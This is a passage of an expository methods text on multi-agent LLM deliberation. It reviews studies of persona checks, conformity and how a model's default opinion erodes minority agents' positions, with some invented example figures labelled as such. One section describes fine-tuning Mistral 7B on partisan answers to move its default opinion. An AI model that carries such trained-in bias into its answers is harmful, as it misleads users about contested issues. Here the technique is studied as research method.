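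The group's starting majority needs the same comparison. Suppose that most agents start on the side of the default in 60 of 100 groups, and that 70 groups end there. All 60 may have stayed while 10 of the other 40 crossed over, or 50 may have stayed while 20 crossed over. The match rate is 70% either way, but a quarter of the groups that started against the default ended up with it in the first case, and half did in the second. If nobody had changed sides, the match rate would still have been 60%. Wan and colleagues report only the final majority, so their figures can't show how much of the match was there before the discussion.

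Even a match well above both baselines wouldn't show that the default caused the verdict. The direct answer and the discussion draw on the same background, so both may favour one side because the facts do. Comparing the GPT-4.1 groups' verdicts with Gemini's direct answers would be one check. If the verdicts match Gemini's answers as often as they match GPT-4.1's, the agreement probably comes from the issue rather than the model. Changing the default or swapping the sides would be a stronger test.

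The comparison could also understate the default's influence on the groups. When asked directly, the model had all the facts, ran at temperature 0 and answered in one word. The agents each had some of the facts, ran at temperature 1.2 and wrote posts as social media users. Given what Trhlik and colleagues found about context, the model may have a different default when it writes posts than when it answers in one word, and the groups may have been following the default for posts.

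A statistical model of the discussion can help measure an agent's default position, provided the researcher tests it on new runs. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* estimates two pulls on each agent, one toward its neighbour's opinion and one toward a fixed internal belief. On medical diagnosis questions, adding the internal belief improved the fit for all three models tested, as extra parameters usually do. On runs not used for fitting, it clearly helped for Llama 3.1 70B, where the statistical model explained 44% of the variation in the agents' changes of opinion with the internal belief and about 5% without it. It gave no improvement on average for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse. An estimated pull toward an internal belief may therefore not be real, even if it fits past discussions well.

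### Two attempts to preserve disagreement

Wan and colleagues tried changing the persona prompt. In the standard version, they told agents to adjust their view only "when sufficiently persuaded"; in an open-minded version, to revise it readily; and in a stubborn version, to keep it unless the evidence against it was overwhelming. Entropy stayed much higher with the stubborn version, but the number of facts that survived changed only modestly and inconsistently. The agents kept their answers, as instructed, but still lost much of the evidence for them, so measuring survival by stance alone would have made the stubborn prompt look successful.

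They also tried mixing models on the news cases. Groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts after three rounds, while groups combining GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 35.7%. The texts from the more varied groups still grew more alike. Their average similarity on BERTScore, a measure of closeness in meaning, rose from 0.233 to 0.303.

The choice of models, rather than their variety, may explain most of the mixed groups' better retention. In fully connected single-model groups on the same news cases, GPT-4.1 kept 32.2% of the critical facts, Gemini 64.8% and Qwen 71.5%. Those figures average 56.2%, only slightly below the mixed groups' 59.8%, and the Gemini and Qwen groups each kept more than the mixed groups did. GPT-4.1 also tends to write less. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe a news article briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words,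 Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. Replacing some GPT agents with models that write more could preserve more facts even if diversity itself contributed nothing.

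## Checking that the persona holds before the discussion starts

After finding out how the model answers without a persona, the designer adds the persona prompts and asks again, before any agent reads what another has written. In the helmet case, each of the five agents answers in its own fresh conversation, with the panel instructions and its persona prompt. Experimenters call this a manipulation check because it tests whether a treatment had its intended effect.

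Skipping the check can distort the survival rate. Suppose a designer runs 100 groups with one liberty agent each, and 50 of those agents oppose compulsory helmets at the end. The survival rate looks like 50%. But if only 70 of the agents would have opposed them before the discussion, the other 30 never held a minority position that could survive or be lost. If all 50 came from those 70, the survival rate was actually 71%.

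### What to ask each agent

A liberty agent should state its value, choose by it, and differ from the other agents, and it can do any one of these without the others. Stating the value is easy, since an agent asked what matters most in public policy will probably repeat "personal liberty" from its prompt. To choose by the value, the agent must apply it to concrete questions, including ones the prompt doesn't cover. The agent is in the minority only when its position differs from the others'. If all five agents oppose a sugar tax, there is no minority on that issue, however well the liberty agent argues from liberty.

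Here are some invented results, with each figure giving the share of 50 separate answers that support the rule:

| Issue | No persona | Liberty persona | Safety persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory cycle helmets for adults | 90% | 12% | 98% |
| Compulsory seat belts in back seats | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| A tax on sugary drinks | 60% | 14% | 72% |
| A ban on swimming in the city's river | 20% | 6% | 24% |

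The liberty persona lowers support for helmets by 78 points and for the sugar tax by 46, so it affects choices beyond the target issue. It hardly changes the answer on seat belts, but many people who care about liberty accept those too. The designer should write down in advance which answers the value implies and leave out issues on which people who share the value disagree.

The safety agents are the bigger worry because the four of them may be little more than copies of the unprompted model. Their support for helmets is 98%, but the model's is already 90% without a persona. On river swimming, where the model opposes a ban by default, the safety persona adds only four points, which could be chance.

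A persona check is most informative on issues where the model's default answer goes against the assigned value. Suppose the persona has no effect. If the model gives the expected answer by default 90% of the time on each of five issues, the agent will still pass all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the model gives the expected answer only 20% of the time, the probability is 0.03%.

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison for agents that operate websites. Its personas combine a broad human value with concrete preferences, and it also runs agents with no value guidance to see what they do by default. Adding concrete preferences limits the check, because researchers can't use an issue the prompt already settles to test whether the agent extends its value to new cases.

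The designer should discard the conversations used to check the persona before the discussion begins. *Silent Dissent* found that an agent that can still see its earlier answer may give in less often.

### Evidence that personas change little

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) gives an early reason to doubt personas. It examines ten datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. The recorded facts about the raters, mostly demographic, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in their ratings. A model given only those facts therefore has little basis for predicting how a person would rate a text.

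Hu and Collier then had six large models predict individual ratings with and without the rater's persona, using 600 ratings from each of four datasets. On the three datasets with five-point scales, adding the persona reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points. GPT-4, the most accurate model overall, did slightly worse with the persona on all three.

One of the larger gains came on a toxicity dataset, where Llama-2-70b's predictions explained 17% of the variance in the ratings without personas and 40% with them. The raters' backgrounds explained only about 3%, so most of the improvement probably did not come from information about the rater. The extra text may have changed how the model used the rating scale. A designer can test for this with a control persona of the same length and style that mentions neither liberty nor safety. If the control persona also shifts the helmet answer,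 part of the liberty persona's apparent effect comes from having any persona.

Personas helped most on texts where raters disagreed often but only by small amounts. Hu and Collier suggest that a persona can shift a model's default prediction from 3 to 4 but struggles to shift it from 0 to 4. A minority agent needs the larger shift when the model has a strong default on the issue.

Later work has mostly added to the doubts. Chen and colleagues' newer models still predicted individuals no better than a demographic lookup table. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports that the story in which a task is set can override an agent's persona instructions. It also cites studies in which personas broke down when researchers rephrased the prompt, extended the dialogue or had agents debate.

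*Consistent but Biased* (2026) summarises research in which the framing of a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that carried over between stories came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. "Opposes rules that protect adults only from themselves" may therefore work better than "values liberty", though it also comes closer to telling the agent how to vote on helmets. The paper also cites studies in which models' descriptions of their own traits did not match their behaviour.

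### Evidence that personas change a lot

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects. They gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, worded each persona in three ways, and ran every combination 50 times. They also ran the models without a persona. Each agent described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the workday descriptions on the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona prompts. On a sample of 20 descriptions, their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

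| Persona | Average self-report | Average observer rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |

To find out what drove the scores, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues fitted the model

score = overall mean + persona + underlying model + prompt wording + remainder.

The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% of the variance in observer ratings. The choice of underlying model accounted for 0.3% and 2.6% respectively, and the wording for less than 1% of either. The remaining variance, about 7%, was between conversations with identical settings.

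These shares depend on how far apart the personas are. With only the moderate and high personas, the reported means and standard deviations imply a persona share of about 71% for self-reports. The prompts also describe the symptoms that the questionnaire measures. For example, the high-symptom prompts tell the agent that it is easily distracted and restless. So an agent can score highly by repeating its prompt, just as the liberty agent can when asked how much it values liberty.

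The row without a persona shows why designers should check more than self-reports. Agents without a persona reported almost as many symptoms as agents with the moderate persona, but their workday descriptions contained hardly any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 even reported fewer symptoms with the moderate persona (15.7) than with none (17.9), while the observer rating of its descriptions rose from 2.6 to 10.0. From the questionnaire alone, the persona would seem to have done the opposite of what was intended.

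In a further experiment, the agents talked for 18 turns with a partner instructed to ask simple questions and offer no opinions. Their self-reports barely changed, but between turns 6 and 18 the observer rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The decline varied by model; for the high persona, it was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude.

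Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues caution that the conversations may have drifted to topics where symptoms don't show, or that the raters may have judged longer texts differently. Still, nobody was arguing with these agents, so a liberty agent might likewise bring up liberty less often over time without any pressure from its peers, and still name it as its first priority when asked. Repeating the check after a neutral conversation as long as the planned discussion would show how much the persona fades by itself.

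### Why the results differ

The two studies' percentages don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The 92.3% is a share of the variation in the models' own scores, while Hu and Collier's 0.5% to 10.6% are shares of the variation in human ratings. A persona could completely change a model's answers without bringing them closer to a real person's.

The tasks also differ. In a symptom questionnaire, the agent answers questions about itself, and the persona prompt practically contains the answers. To predict how a particular person would rate a tweet for toxicity, the model has to infer the rating from that person's age, gender or attitudes, because the persona description contains nothing about the tweet.

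Hu and Collier's results support this explanation. They also tested personas on 21 questions from an American election survey. A person's background strongly predicts the answers to some of these questions, such as presidential vote, where it explained 72% of the variance. The more background explained, the better the models did with personas. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. Where background explained less than 10%, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing.

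Asking an agent about itself doesn't guarantee that its persona will have a large effect, however. De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, had language models play randomly generated people and fill in questionnaires about their own well-being. Demographic details alone explained no meaningful variance in the depression, anxiety or stress scores, but they did help to explain life satisfaction, for which income was one of the strongest predictors. Whether the persona contains something relevant to the question seems to matter most.

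The persona instruction "Put personal liberty first" bears directly on whether helmets should be compulsory. It gives much less guidance on whether taxpayers should cover the cost of head injuries, or whether the rule should also apply to teenagers. The discussion may well turn to those questions, so the designer should include them in the check. A persona with only demographic details, such as a 45-year-old cyclist from Leeds, leaves the model to infer even a position on compulsory helmets.

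### Why spread of opinion is not enough

A designer who wants a varied group may measure how far apart the agents' opinions are and take a wide spread as proof that the personas work. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested how much detail it takes to produce that spread. Seven models answered 100 open questions taken from real users' conversations with chatbots, at five depths of persona:

- None: a generic instruction to be a helpful assistant.
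- Role: one sentence naming an occupation.
- Basic: the occupation plus name, age, race, gender and location.
- Mid: education, income, marital status, religion and political leaning as well.
- Pro: all of this plus a life story of about 150 words.

The four deeper levels described the same 20 people. A separate model extracted the individual opinions from each answer, and Yao converted every opinion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The main measure of diversity is the average distance between pairs of these vectors,

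D = average of (1 − cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)) over all pairs of opinions,

where the cosine is close to 1 for opinions with similar meanings. When each persona answered alone, the results were as follows:

| Model | None | Role | Basic | Mid | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | .598 | .666 | .685 | .676 | .702 |
| GPT-mini | .577 | .610 | .580 | .589 | .597 |
| Gemini | .629 | .713 | .694 | .701 | .722 |
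| Kimi | .623 | .708 | .683 | .686 | .705 |
| Llama | .535 | .576 | .595 | .597 | .616 |
| Grok | .626 | .654 | .651 | .658 | .665 |
| Qwen | .607 | .683 | .676 | .681 | .695 |

One sentence about an occupation produced most of the total gain in diversity. For Llama, it accounted for about half of the difference between no persona and a full life story. For Kimi and GPT-mini, it increased diversity more than the life story did. Adding basic demographic details significantly reduced diversity for GPT-mini, Gemini and Kimi but increased it for DeepSeek and Llama. Yao suggests that demographic details may sometimes push the model toward stereotypes. Raising the temperature or asking the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

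Yao warns that the measure captures the range of viewpoints and could reward opinions that are off-topic or implausible. Similarly, Hu and Collier think persona prompting may be enough if the aim is only more varied text, but call for thorough validation if the aim is to simulate people faithfully.

If the five helmet agents were a surgeon, a courier, a hairdresser, an insurance broker and a teacher, they might all support the law but write about brain injuries, summer heat, flattened hair, premiums and school rules. A measure of text similarity would place their opinions far apart, even though the group contained no minority. The same measure may place "adults should have to wear helmets" and "adults should not have to wear helmets" close together, because they share a subject and most of their words. To find out whether the liberty agent holds its value, the designer has to check which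 side its answers take.

Even without personas, some of the variation in a model's answers is noise. When Yao randomly split DeepSeek's answers into two halves, about 29% of the opinion clusters in one half had no close match in the other. A designer should therefore compare the gap between the liberty and safety agents with the gap between two liberty agents that have identical prompts.

The variety that personas produce may also shrink once agents talk. Giving agents a full life story instead of no persona raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when they answered alone, but by only 15% in five-agent discussions. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the discussions used five personas and the separate answers used 20.

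### Validating the text of a persona

A designer can also test the persona prompt itself, as Flechtner did for the pilot in which personas pushed the agents' opening answers far apart. The personas came from real citizens' assemblies on energy in Australia, a bridge in Fremantle and health care in Switzerland. For each topic, Flechtner grouped the participants into five clusters by how they had rated a list of statements about it, then picked the five statements on which each cluster's average rating differed most from the whole assembly's.

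One model turned those five positions into a short description of a viewpoint, with no demographic details. Another model saw only the description and the full list of statements. It chose the five statements that best matched the viewpoint and said whether such a person would rate each one high or low. Flechtner accepted the persona if at least three of the five choices were right and at least three of those had the right direction. Otherwise, the first model rewrote the description for another test. All 15 personas passed, after an average of about six attempts.

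This is a demanding test of the text, since random guesses from a list of 30 statements would pass only about 0.3% of the time. But a description could still pass with two of its five defining positions missing. The test also doesn't measure how common a viewpoint is. One of the Swiss clusters contained a single participant out of 56, yet its persona took one of the five seats in every group on that topic.

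Flechtner measured the effect of discussion with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate the statements, called considerations, and rank a few policy options, before and after they deliberate. For each pair of participants, let ρ(C) be the correlation between their ratings and ρ(P) the correlation between their rankings. Then

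DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(C) − ρ(P)| over all pairs.

The liberty agent and a safety agent lower the score if they agree about the considerations yet rank the policies in opposite orders, but not if they disagree about both to the same extent.

The main study covered 1,980 runs on 12 topics and used no personas. Agents with detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised their DRI by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. The agents' gain was not reliable across topics. It was largest for the Fremantle bridge, a concrete local question, and negative for Swiss health care and a begging policy in Uppsala. The agents scored about the same as people on an automated measure of how respectful and well justified the discussion was. The agents' survey answers also ended slightly further apart than they began, so agents that share a model don't always converge.

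In the persona pilot, which had 60 discussions, the DRI fell by 0.058, which could easily be chance. Agents came to agree more about the considerations (+0.066) but not about the policies (−0.008). People in the assemblies on those topics had come to agree more about both, with a larger rise for policies (+0.104) than for considerations (+0.077). Flechtner concludes that the agents tended to adjust their considerations to match their policy preferences. But that should have brought the two sets of correlations closer together and raised the DRI.

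The agents' policy rankings may also have stayed the same because the persona prompt had largely supplied them. Flechtner built the clusters from considerations alone so that agents would derive their own policy preferences. But the prompt for writing the personas included a question about which policies the viewpoint would support or oppose, and one Swiss persona strongly supports health contributions based on income. The agents also had instructions to keep to their viewpoint in both the survey and the discussion, and they could see their earlier rankings when they answered again.

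A persona text can pass validation and still have little effect on an agent's answers. The wide opening distance shows that the agents differed from one another, but Flechtner doesn't report whether each agent's answers matched its own persona. If the agents had answered according to each other's personas, the distance would have been the same.

The agents also started further apart than the people in the assemblies. Some of this is expected because each group had one agent from every cluster, whereas two people in an assembly often belong to the same one. The personas' wording may also have contributed. In one persona, any alteration to the Fremantle bridge is "an act of cultural erasure", which may be stronger than the underlying ratings justify.

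A better check uses the survey that agents already fill in before the discussion. A designer can compare each agent's ratings with those of the real cluster, both on the five statements behind the agent's persona and on the other statements in the list. The other statements are a harder test because the agent can't copy those answers from its prompt.

If an agent fails, the designer can rewrite its prompt and test it again, using a pass mark chosen before any discussion begins. The pass mark should be lower than perfect consistency, because a designer who keeps rewriting to reach perfect consistency may end up with another prompt that forbids the agent to change its mind.

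## Placing the minority on both sides of the default

Even if a persona check confirms that the liberty agent opposes compulsory helmets before the discussion starts, the agent is still both outnumbered and arguing against its model's default. To separate these two conditions, the designer runs the discussion twice, first with one liberty agent facing four safety agents, then with one safety agent facing four liberty agents. The model, group size, number of rounds, speaking order, temperature and panel instructions stay the same.

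The lone agent is outnumbered four to one in both arrangements. But without a persona, the model supports compulsory helmets 90% of the time, so the lone agent's position opposes the model's default in the first arrangement and matches it in the second.

### An invented example

Suppose the designer runs 100 groups in each arrangement and counts only groups in which every agent started on its assigned side. The lone liberty agent still opposes compulsory helmets at the end in 15% of groups. The lone safety agent still supports them in 65%. Then

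mean survival = (15 + 65) / 2 = 40%

default effect = (65 − 15) / 2 = 25 points.

The default raises a minority's survival 25 points above the mean when it is on the minority's side and lowers it by the same amount when it is on the other side. The standard error of this effect is about 3 points with 100 groups per arrangement, and would be about 7 with 20.

Researchers who ran only the first arrangement would find that minority values disappear in 85% of groups, and might warn against using agents in consultations. If they ran only the second, they would find that about two-thirds of minorities hold out against a four-to-one majority, and might recommend the same protocol to protect dissent.

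The designer should also record whether the majority agents change their positions. In the second arrangement, four agents argue against their model's default, and some may drift toward it. If three of them switch to supporting helmets, the safety agent has kept its position but is no longer in a minority. A survival rate of 65% could therefore include many groups in which most agents came to agree with the lone agent.

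Swapping the sides on one issue also swaps the persona texts, and one text may be stronger than the other. A second issue with the opposite default helps here. In the earlier invented figures, the model supported a ban on river swimming only 20% of the time, so on that issue the liberty agent has the default on its side. The designer can run both values on both issues, which gives four arrangements. Here are some invented survival rates:

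| Lone agent's value | Helmets (default favours the rule) | River swimming (default opposes the ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 15% | 60% |
| Safety | 65% | 20% |

Averaged over the two issues, liberty survives 37.5% of the time and safety 42.5%, so neither persona has much of an advantage. Minorities with the default on their side survive 62.5% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the others. If the safety agent had done better on both issues, the designer would have to suspect its persona prompt. The gap between the two sides should be smaller on an issue with a weak default, such as the sugar tax at 60%, which gives the designer another check.

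### What the swap can and can't separate

The log-odds formula used earlier for the helmet case shows which unknowns the swap isolates. Let p be the persona's push toward the assigned value. The lone agent has four peers against it, so its log-odds of keeping its position are

2(p − 4λ − b) / T when the default is against it, and

2(p − 4λ + b) / T when the default is on its side,

where λ is conformity, b is the strength of the default and T is the noise. Half the difference between the two is 2b/T, which contains neither the persona nor conformity. The average is 2(p − 4λ)/T, which contains no default.

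Survival rates of 15% and 65% correspond to log-odds of −1.73 and 0.62. With T = 1, that gives b = 0.59 and p − 4λ = −0.28. The designer can now estimate the default's pull but still can't separate the effect of conformity from that of the persona. The results fit a persona with no effect and weak conformity (p = 0, λ = 0.07), but they also fit a strong persona and strong conformity (p = 1.72, λ = 0.5). As before, the designer can separate these effects only by varying the number of opposing peers.

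The mean log-odds also converts back to a slightly different average, 36% rather than 40%, because a given change in log-odds changes the percentage less near 0% and 100%. The two averages will differ more when one arrangement has a survival rate close to 0% or 100%.

### Partisan agents that drift toward the default

The best early evidence that a default can cause such drift comes from *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). The researchers staged debates between Republican and Democrat agents on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the four issues that most divided the parties in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. The model itself wrote 40 Republican and 40 Democrat life stories, each including the character's position on all four issues. A third "default" agent received only the instruction "You are an American."

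The agents spoke in turn, starting with a randomly chosen speaker. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10. Taubenfeld and colleagues left these ratings out of the conversation history, so no agent could see its own earlier ratings or anyone else's. They repeated each debate 40 times with different characters and averaged the ratings. The agents wrote their speeches at temperature 1 but gave their ratings at temperature 0, which removed one source of random variation.

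The default agent's rating barely moved, while the partisans' ratings drifted toward it. On gun violence, racism and climate change, the default agent started closer to the Democrat, and the Republican moved a long way toward them. On illegal immigration, the default agent favoured neither side, and both partisans moved toward the middle. Most of the change came in the first round, with little after the third.

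In a sample debate on climate change, the Republican agent first argued that the proposed solutions would cripple the economy. By its last turn, it was "open to finding a solution that balances both sides", though it still considered illegal immigration more pressing.

In the three-way debates, peer pressure could explain the Republican's concessions, because two of the three agents leaned the other way. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore removed the default agent. The partisans still drifted toward its position, even though each now faced only one opponent.

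Taubenfeld and colleagues also paired Republicans with other Republicans. These agents moderated their views toward the default, with or without the default agent present, and pairs of Democrats moved toward it as well. If two agents meet halfway, their average rating doesn't change, so this can't explain the drift. The drift also differs from the result of a human experiment they cite from England, in which groups made up only of Labour supporters or only of Conservative supporters became more polarized.

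However, these debates didn't place the two parties on opposite sides of the model's default, which leaned toward the Democrat on three issues and toward neither on the fourth. A sceptic could say that the model writes unconvincing Republicans, or that a Republican persona fades faster than a Democrat one. Even the drift among Republican pairs could be personas fading, as with the ADHD personas described earlier.

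### Moving the default and keeping the personas

Taubenfeld and colleagues answered part of this objection by changing the model. They wrote 10 questions about American politics and had the model write 90 similar ones. A Republican agent answered each of the 100 questions 20 times, producing 2,000 examples. They then fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on these answers so that it would give Republican answers without a Republican persona. Afterwards they reran the debates with the original life stories.

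This test used Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights. The table shows how the default agent rated the seriousness of racism in the last round of the debate. The value r controls how many parameters the training could adjust. The last version was then trained further to prefer Republican answers to Democrat ones. MMLU is a general test of knowledge and problem solving.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Default agent's rating of racism (0–10) | MMLU score |
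|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.4 | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 16 | 5.1 | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 64 | 4.3 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 128 | 2.5 | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned, r = 256 | 1.9 | 48.6% |
| With preference training, r = 8 | 0.4 | 57.0% |

The ratings in the table show only that the training moved the default. More importantly, the partisan agents' ratings moved with it. After fine-tuning on Republican answers, agents with unchanged life stories rated climate change, gun violence and racism as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning on Democrat answers shifted their ratings the other way or left them almost unchanged.

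The debates used the r = 256 version, which had lost about 10 points on MMLU, so general damage to the model could explain some of the change in the agents. But damage alone would not move ratings in opposite directions depending on which party's answers the model had learned.

It is less clear whether the training changed the agents' drift or their starting points. On climate change, the ratings of all three agents shifted downward. A Republican agent's ratings would also shift downward if training lowered only its starting point and it still moved just as far toward its opponent. A replication should report each agent's change from its first rating as well as the ratings themselves.

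All three models in the study date from 2023. The main results come from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found similar patterns with Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B. With Mistral, only the agent further from the default moved. Current models are far more capable and may hold a persona better, so the size of the drift in these older models is a poor guide to how much a designer will see today. The method is still useful, since anyone with access to a model's weights can repeat it.

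### The same split with two models

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, varied the size of the minority. Their 100 agents discussed the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. The agents started out strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it is, split 50/50, 70/30 or 90/10. In each encounter, an agent heard a neighbour's argument and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved its opinion one step toward the neighbour's on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one step away.

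They also varied homophily, the tendency of agents to have neighbours who share their opinion. Every combination had ten runs, each lasting 100 rounds.

With Llama 3.2 3B, opinions in evenly split groups moved toward agreement unless agents were connected only to their own side. The same happened with a 30% minority when most connections crossed between the sides. Even a minority of 10 agents pulled the population toward agreement when every connection crossed between the sides. With Gemma 3 4B, the original splits hardly changed in any network. A designer using Llama might have concluded that small minorities can win over a population, while one using Gemma might have concluded that minorities survive but persuade nobody.

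The Gemma agents' opinions were stable unless Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. With that information, the minority in the 90/10 split grew substantially if its members were connected only to the majority, but otherwise the majority stayed near its original size. Some of the apparent stability could also come from a mismatch between the prompt and the simulation. The prompt said the third option was to "IGNORE" the agent's own original opinion, but the simulation left that opinion unchanged when an agent chose it.

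In the unequal splits, the minority always held "strongly agree". Cau and colleagues chose this because earlier work suggested that models accept positive opinions more readily, and they wanted to see whether this tendency persisted when only a small minority held the positive opinion. But without a minority that strongly disagrees, they can't tell how much of Llama's shift came from the minority and how much from the model's own tendency to move toward agreement. The even split suggests that this tendency contributed, since the Llama agents moved toward agreement there too.

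The experiment also has only one topic, two small models and one network for each level of homophily. Adding a minority that disagrees would improve it with little extra work. Rewording the statement to say that the ship is different would then distinguish a preference for one answer about the ship from a preference for the word "agree".

### Minorities that start on either side

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running the swap on a large scale. The study tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, usually in groups of 50 agents. The agents had no personas. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions, without any arguments or its own previous answer, and chose which of the two opinions to support.

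Their measure of the group's opinion, m, is the share supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. They found that an agent's probability of choosing the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's bias in the group setting. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. An agent is equally likely to choose either option when m = −h, so h also measures how large a lead the other side needs to cancel the bias. If h is 0.3, the lead must be 30 points, or a split of 65 to 35.

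For one pair of options, Gemma 3 27B agents chose between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. Groups that started evenly divided always ended up favouring self-identification, showing a bias towards it. Groups that started with a majority for self-identification also always ended up favouring it, so the minority opposing the bias lost. When the minority favoured self-identification, it won some runs and lost others if it started with 30% of the group, but lost virtually every run if it started with 10%.

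When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model always ended on renewable energy, even when very few agents started there. On the gender pair, Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its preferred side, whatever the starting split. The default's effect on a minority of a given size can therefore be negligible or overwhelming, so a designer can't apply an estimate from one issue or model to another.

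De Marzo and colleagues also worked out when a majority against the bias can last. Conformity must exceed 1, and the bias must be smaller than

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. They tested this by starting groups with about 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavoured, using 20 random opinion pairs for each model and 10 runs for each pair. The formula correctly separated most pairs on which the majority held from those on which the tiny minority took over. About 60% of the pairs were in the first category for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

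The results from these newer models suggest that the problem isn't limited to the models of 2023. But the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent defends an assigned value, because it didn't assign any.

### Why more copies can strengthen the default

Enlarging a group of copies can make its outcome more dependent on the model's default. In the word-matching game described earlier, Flint and colleagues found that larger groups of copies ended more reliably on the same word. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 63% of the smallest groups shown settled on "African". In progressively larger groups, the share rose to 72%, 98% and 100%.

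The result was more certain in larger groups because luck mattered less. A few chance choices at the start can settle the result in a small group, but such accidents mostly cancel out in a large one, where a slight tendency in how agents respond to one another determines the winner. Agents in larger groups didn't face more peers at once, since each agent met one partner at a time and remembered only its last five meetings. The size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

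That tendency isn't always visible in a single agent. When choosing between "her" and "his", agents on all four models had nearly identical preferences before the game began, but groups of 24 settled on "her" with Qwen and Phi models and on "his" with GPT-4o and Llama. A designer should therefore test both single agents and groups that start evenly divided before deciding which side of an issue is the default. If the two results differ, labelling an arrangement "with the default" would be misleading.

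Okawa describes a different way for numbers to matter, in which each agent sees more peers as the group grows. For a yes-or-no question, the group's average answer in the next round is

m(t+1) = tanh[(λz m(t) + h ± γ/2) / T] + η(t).

Here λ is again conformity and T the noise, which Okawa controls with the sampling temperature. The other terms are:

- m(t): the average answer in round t, counting yes as 1 and no as −1.
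- z: the average number of peers whose answers an agent sees.
- h: the pull toward a correct answer, which is zero on a question that has none. De Marzo and colleagues use the same letter for bias.
- γ: the strength of the model's initial bias, with a plus sign if it favours yes and a minus sign if it favours no.
- η(t): random fluctuation, which shrinks as agents see more peers.

Small biases can grow into near-unanimity once λz/T exceeds roughly 1. For example, in a model with λ = 0.2, T = 1 and a slight bias toward yes (γ/2 = 0.05), an agent on its own says yes 52.5% of the time. If we ignore random fluctuation, a group of five, where each agent sees four peers and λz/T is 0.8, settles at about 61% yes. A group of eleven, where each agent sees ten peers and λz/T is 2, settles at about 98%.

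The group of eleven can also settle at about 2% yes if it starts with a large enough majority for no. Adding copies therefore strengthens the default when a group starts near an even split, but it can keep a large majority against the default in place. The minority loses in both cases, so it matters whether the minority started for or against the default.

The equation assumes that each additional peer adds the same amount of influence. If agents instead respond to the proportion of peers who disagree, a larger group reduces random fluctuation but doesn't increase the influence on each agent. Okawa estimated negative conformity for the GPT models on the gender-stereotype task, and a model with negative conformity would resist a growing majority. Okawa expects small groups to show a gradual change rather than a sharp threshold, so results with five agents may vary widely from run to run.

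Temperature needs the same care as group size. When Okawa had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommend investments, they agreed on heavily American portfolios within one or two rounds at low temperature, but much less at high temperature. Conformity may explain this, but so may each agent's own bias, which has more effect at low temperature. By the formula, an agent with no peers and a bias of 0.1 gives its favoured answer 55% of the time at T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.1. If the two arrangements of a side swap run at different temperatures, the difference between them no longer measures the default effect.

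Okawa extends the equation to agents that run on different models by giving each agent its own conformity and bias, then averaging their responses. Groups of three agents running the same model (GPT-4.1, Llama 405B or DeepSeek V3) ended with average answers between −0.7 and 0.5 as Okawa varied an added bias, while groups with one agent of each model stayed between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa predicted the mixed groups' results fairly closely from the behaviour of the single-model groups alone.

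A narrower range doesn't show that mixed groups protect minorities. If one model leans toward yes and another toward no, their average will be closer to zero even if neither influences the other. Mixing sampling temperatures within a single model also reduced bias on the investment task, so the effect doesn't require different models.

### Whether one side has the better arguments

It is still possible that agents move toward the default because that side has the stronger case. Evidence about head injuries might persuade any careful listener, and the same evidence could explain why the model's default is yes.

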